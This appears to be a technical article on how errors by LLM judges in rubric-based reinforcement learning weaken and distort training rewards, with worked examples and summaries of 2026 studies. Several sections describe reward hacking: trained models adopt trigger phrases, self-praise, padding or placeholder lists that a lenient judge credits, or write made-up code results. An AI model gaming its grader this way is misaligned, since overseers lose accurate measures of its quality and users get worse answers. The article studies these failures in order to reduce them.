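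A hypothetical rubric has ten equally weighted items, five factual and five stylistic. The judge gets 5% of the factual verdicts and 25% of the stylistic ones wrong. Its errors go in both directions and are independent.

| | Factual items | Stylistic items |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 25% |
| Expected rise in the reward for one more item met | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Variance of one verdict around its expected value | 0.0475 | 0.1875 |
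| Share of the reward's noise variance | 20% | 80% |

The variance of a verdict with error rate e is e(1 − e). Adding up the ten variances and multiplying by the squared weight, 0.01, gives 0.01175, so the noise in the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.108. This standard deviation is larger than the average gain in reward when an answer meets one more item of either kind.

If two answers differ only in that one meets an extra factual item, the judge gives that answer the higher reward about 72% of the time, counting each tie as half. If the extra item is stylistic, the rate falls to 63%. If the reward used only the five factual items, the judge would rank the factually better answer higher 88% of the time, so unreliable grading of style also makes it harder for the model being trained to learn facts.

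Training can recover from this because it uses many answers. The average difference reaches twice its standard error after about 12 such pairs for a factual item and about 38 for a stylistic one.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the judge scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely.

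Subtracting the average removes the term a from the formula, so a lenient judge does no harm in this respect if it is equally lenient with every answer. But the factor 1 − a − b remains, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales all the differences together, so it cannot restore the balance between items. In the example, a factual item still counts 1.8 times as much as a stylistic one, although the rubric weights them equally.

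The division can also magnify noise. Even when eight answers are equally good, the judge's errors make their rewards differ, and the division scales those differences up to the same size as real ones. This may get worse as training goes on, because once every answer meets all the factual items, the only real differences left are in style, where the judge is least reliable.

### Disagreement is not an error rate

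Studies usually report how often a judge disagrees with experts, but that number cannot go straight into the formula as an error rate, because the experts make mistakes too. Suppose a judge disagrees with an expert on 25% of items and the expert is wrong on 10%. If their errors are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

0.25 = e(1 − 0.10) + 0.10(1 − e)

The judge's error rate e is then about 19%. A stylistic item would keep 62% of its signal instead of 50%.

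If the judge's errors are not independent of the expert's, the same disagreement is consistent with a judge error rate anywhere from 15% to 35%. The rate is 15% if the judge is never wrong on the same items as the expert, and 35% if it repeats all of the expert's mistakes and adds its own. Model judges often share mistakes with one another, so they may well share some with experts, in which case the 19% estimate, which assumes independence, would be too low.

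The calculation also assumes that each item has a right answer. For some stylistic items, experts may hold different standards and keep disagreeing however carefully they read. Such an item has a share p of experts who would mark it as met, but no true state z. The mark of one expert picked at random has a variance of p(1 − p). If 60% of experts find a reply empathetic, the variance is 0.24, more than the 0.1875 in the example. Even a judge that reproduced each expert's mark exactly would pass this variance on to the reward.

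Disagreement on subjective items would not always look like noise. If one expert's standard applies to all the answers for a prompt, the marks for those answers are consistent with each other, but the standard changes from prompt to prompt, so training might reward warmth on one question and brevity on the next.

### How much random error can training absorb?

Most of the experiments use maths or code, where a program can check the answer and researchers can add errors at a known rate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the errors. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

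Two other results seem to conflict but can both be right. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), models trained with up to 30% wrong reference answers scored close to models trained on clean data in most settings. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses at 20–30% and concludes that no level of noise is safe. A loss of a few points is measurable and still leaves a model close to the clean result.

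How the errors are spread also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of answer groups lowered performance by no more than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. A rubric judge's errors are more like individual reversals, because they change how answers to the same prompt compare.

These thresholds do not carry over directly to rubrics. In maths, one grading error reverses the whole reward, whereas in a ten-item rubric it changes a tenth of it. But answers to the same prompt often differ by only an item or two, so these smaller errors can still decide which answer scores higher.

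*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains why some wrong labels do more damage than others. A wrong label reinforces a mistake only if the model produces the answer marked correct. Otherwise, it just wastes a training example. A judge might accept some odd phrase as proof of empathy, but this has no effect on a model that never writes the phrase.

Errors that depend on the form of an answer can be much more harmful than the formula suggests. Cai and colleagues trained a small maths model with a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers. The checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, such as answers without the usual box around the result. The factor 1 − a − b was positive in both cases (0.75 and 0.35), so the model should have learned more slowly but in the right direction. Instead, its average score over six benchmarks fell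 from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. A rubric judge would make a similar error if it missed empathy more often in short replies than in long ones.

### Errors that a model can exploit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Averaging reduces the noise but makes the bias stand out more. If a judge marks "shows empathy" as met whenever a reply opens with "I'm so sorry to hear that", replies with that phrase will reliably score higher over thousands of answers, and the model will learn to use it everywhere. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

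*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic grading errors, using sums that a program could check perfectly. Random errors at moderate rates only delayed learning. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

Wrongly accepting answers had more serious effects. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", one model learned to start with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. But once nearly all its answers earned the reward, it had little left to learn from. Gupta and Joshi report that it ended at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The error rate at the start of training did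 not predict these outcomes.

A strict judge is therefore probably safer in training than a lenient one that makes the same number of errors. But strictness still has side effects that do not show up in a test of arithmetic. For example, if a judge wrongly fails short replies on empathy, the model can avoid those failures by padding every reply.

Wang and colleagues tested biases closer to style. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on health conversations and instruction-following tasks. In each biased run, a second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever it detected one chosen feature. The table shows the HealthBench scores of the models trained on health conversations.

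| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 |
| Bonus for specific words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a tone with blessing phrases | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The tone bonus removed nearly all the benefit of training, and the self-praise bonus left the model worse than before training. A bonus of 0.5 is large, though, equal to five items in a ten-item rubric. The model also never learned to exploit the tone bonus on the instruction-following tasks, probably because it rarely wrote the phrases that earned it there.

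Hacking began anywhere between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin earlier when good answers already contained the rewarded feature more often than bad ones. This pattern is based on only six runs, but it is worrying for style because kind phrases often appear in replies that really are considerate. Training would therefore reinforce the phrases from the beginning, along with the consideration.

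### Reward hacking with ordinary judges

Reward hacking also happens without an artificial bonus. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the judges' verdicts against a panel of three frontier models.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17.1% of the medical items, wrongly marking 10.3% as met and 6.8% as not met. These are shares of all items, whereas the formula's a and b are shares of unmet and met items, respectively. Disagreement measured before training also understates disagreement during training. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the medical items for which the model being trained had just begun to earn credit. By the end, they rejected 65%.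 With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Most of the mistakes were about content. The judges gave credit when an answer met only part of an item, only implied the required point, or mentioned a related idea instead. A model can therefore exploit factual items as well as stylistic ones, especially items with several requirements.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that general items about style may be easier to exploit because items such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized" recur across many prompts. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted list can earn credit for organisation each time, whatever the list contains. An item about the dose of one drug gives the model no such shortcut on other questions.

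In their main medical run, also judged by GPT-4o-mini, the model's score from that judge kept rising to 72%, while its score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Late in the run, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. GPT-4o-mini's errors almost all favoured the model. It marked no more than 3.1% of items as not met when the stronger judge marked them as met.

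The two studies are not fully independent evidence, because they use the same weak judge and rubrics from the same collection. Both also use models to supply the reference verdicts. Neither trains one model on factual items and another on stylistic items with equal error rates, which would directly test whether style is easier to exploit.

### More complicated research plans

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* shows what can happen when a judge is poor at assessing one quality. The reward was the share of rubric items met, minus a penalty for plans longer than 750 words or in the wrong format. The researchers set the word limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans, applying seven general checks to each item, including one for cost and effort.

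As training went on, this grader gave the plans higher and higher scores on cost and effort, while Claude-4-Sonnet, whose scores did not count towards the reward, gave them lower ones. Similarly, the experts preferred the trained model's plan on feasibility only 36.4% of the time. The researchers link the two results, suggesting that the plans became more complicated because the grader was bad at judging cost and effort.

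That is plausible but not proven. Adding steps to a plan is an easy way to cover more rubric items, so plans might have grown more complicated even with a better grader. A comparison run in which a stronger model graded only cost and effort would help separate the two causes.

Training still improved the plans overall, with the average score from experts rising from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. An imperfect reward can improve answers in general while making them worse on the quality that the grader judges poorly.

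The total score is also a poor warning of lost feasibility. Claude-4-Sonnet's overall assessment of the plans began to diverge from the training grader's around step 120. The researchers used the model from step 100, but its plans had already become less feasible.

### What to do with a disputed item

Developers can score a disputed item by the majority's mark or by the share of graders who mark it as met. They can also give the item less weight or remove it.

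**The majority's mark** is simple and works well when graders disagree because of random slips, but less well when they are really divided. If 60% of experts would mark an item as met, a panel of three will return "not met" about 35% of the time. The mark also doesn't show how close the vote was, so a response earns the same reward from a bare majority as from a unanimous panel.

A majority of model judges can be even less reliable. Pan and colleagues tested four model judges on items that people had marked. The judges were right 96.6% of the time when they were unanimous, but on disputed items their majority was right only 69.5% of the time. If errors were equally common in both directions, a disputed item would keep just 39% of its signal. A final review by two other models raised accuracy to 85.4%, but it left items unmarked when those two disagreed.

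**The share of experts** who accept an answer keeps information that the majority's mark loses. An answer that 60% of experts accept gets 0.6 for the item, and one that 40% accept gets 0.4. The share is also less noisy. With three experts drawn from a pool split 60:40, its standard deviation is 0.28, compared with 0.48 for the majority's mark.

Training produces too many new answers to pay several experts to mark each one, so a model judge has to predict what share of experts would give each mark. To learn this, the judge needs examples that record every expert's mark, but many datasets keep only the final label.

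Training pushes the model towards the highest expected reward, so it still favours the majority's taste when the reward is the share of experts who mark an item as met. If 60% of experts prefer a warm opening and 40% find it patronising, the model will learn to write the warm opening every time, as it would with the majority's mark. But using the share makes the item less important. Switching from the less popular opening to the more popular one adds only a fifth of an item to the reward, so the model is less likely to give up a fact for it.

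Giving subjective items less weight can work surprisingly well when errors are random. The next table shows how often the judge ranks the better of two answers higher in the ten-item example, again counting half of the ties as correct.

| Treatment of the five stylistic items | Better by one factual item | Better by one stylistic item |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 72% | 63% |
| Half weight | 83% | 61% |
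| Removed | 88% | 50% |
| Corrected for error rates | 64% | 64% |

Halving the weight on stylistic items loses only 2 percentage points on style and gains 11 on facts, because most of the noise came from those items. However, the reward then understates how much style was supposed to matter. If a clinic cares as much about empathy as about completeness, the model will still learn to favour completeness whenever the two conflict.

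The last row uses a correction that Cai and colleagues propose for maths rewards, applied here to each rubric item. It replaces the verdict v with (v − a) / (1 − a − b), which makes every item's expected contribution match its intended weight. But the correction nearly doubles the noise, from 0.108 to 0.201, and requires good estimates of a and b, which are hard to get for items on which experts disagree.

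**Removing** subjective items gives the cleanest reward, but training then no longer rewards the qualities they describe. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% depended on checking that claims were true or on leaving something out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but when the same judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

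This suggests that a model can get worse at something the reward barely covers, though it does not directly test removal, because no filter had taken these qualities out of the rubrics. Rubric writers could well leave out conciseness because graders disagree on how long an answer should be, and training would then encourage the model to write more.

The co-scientist study tested this more directly by training a smaller model without the seven general checks, so that the grader judged only whether the plan addressed each item. According to Claude-4-Sonnet, this model's plans met 19.8% of the items, compared with 29.7% for the full method. The checks seem to have provided a useful signal, even though models agree poorly on several of them. However, the comparison favours the full method because Claude-4-Sonnet applied the same seven checks.

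*CalibratedRubric* removes the items that judges dispute, but this leaves in the errors that judges share, which are the ones a model can exploit. Giving disputed items less weight does not solve this problem either, because a shortcut that earns half as much reward still benefits the model if it works on every prompt.

Yang and colleagues instead left out a random selection of about 30% or 50% of a rubric's items at each training step. They used the same selection for all the answers to a prompt, so no shortcut was rewarded every time. In the main medical runs, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was 28.2% with the full rubric and 30.1% with half of the items left out. A method that gave more weight to items on which the answers' verdicts varied most scored 27.0%. Noise may partly explain the lower score. When answers are equally good, verdicts with a 25% error rate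 vary about four times as much as verdicts with a 5% error rate, so this method can give the most weight to the least reliable items.

These differences are small, and each comes from a single run per method. Randomly leaving out half of the rubric items also did little for style. At the end of the main comparison, the stronger judge marked 35.9% of communication items as met, compared with 35.4% with the full rubric. For context-awareness items, the difference was larger, at 44.0% compared with 31.3%.
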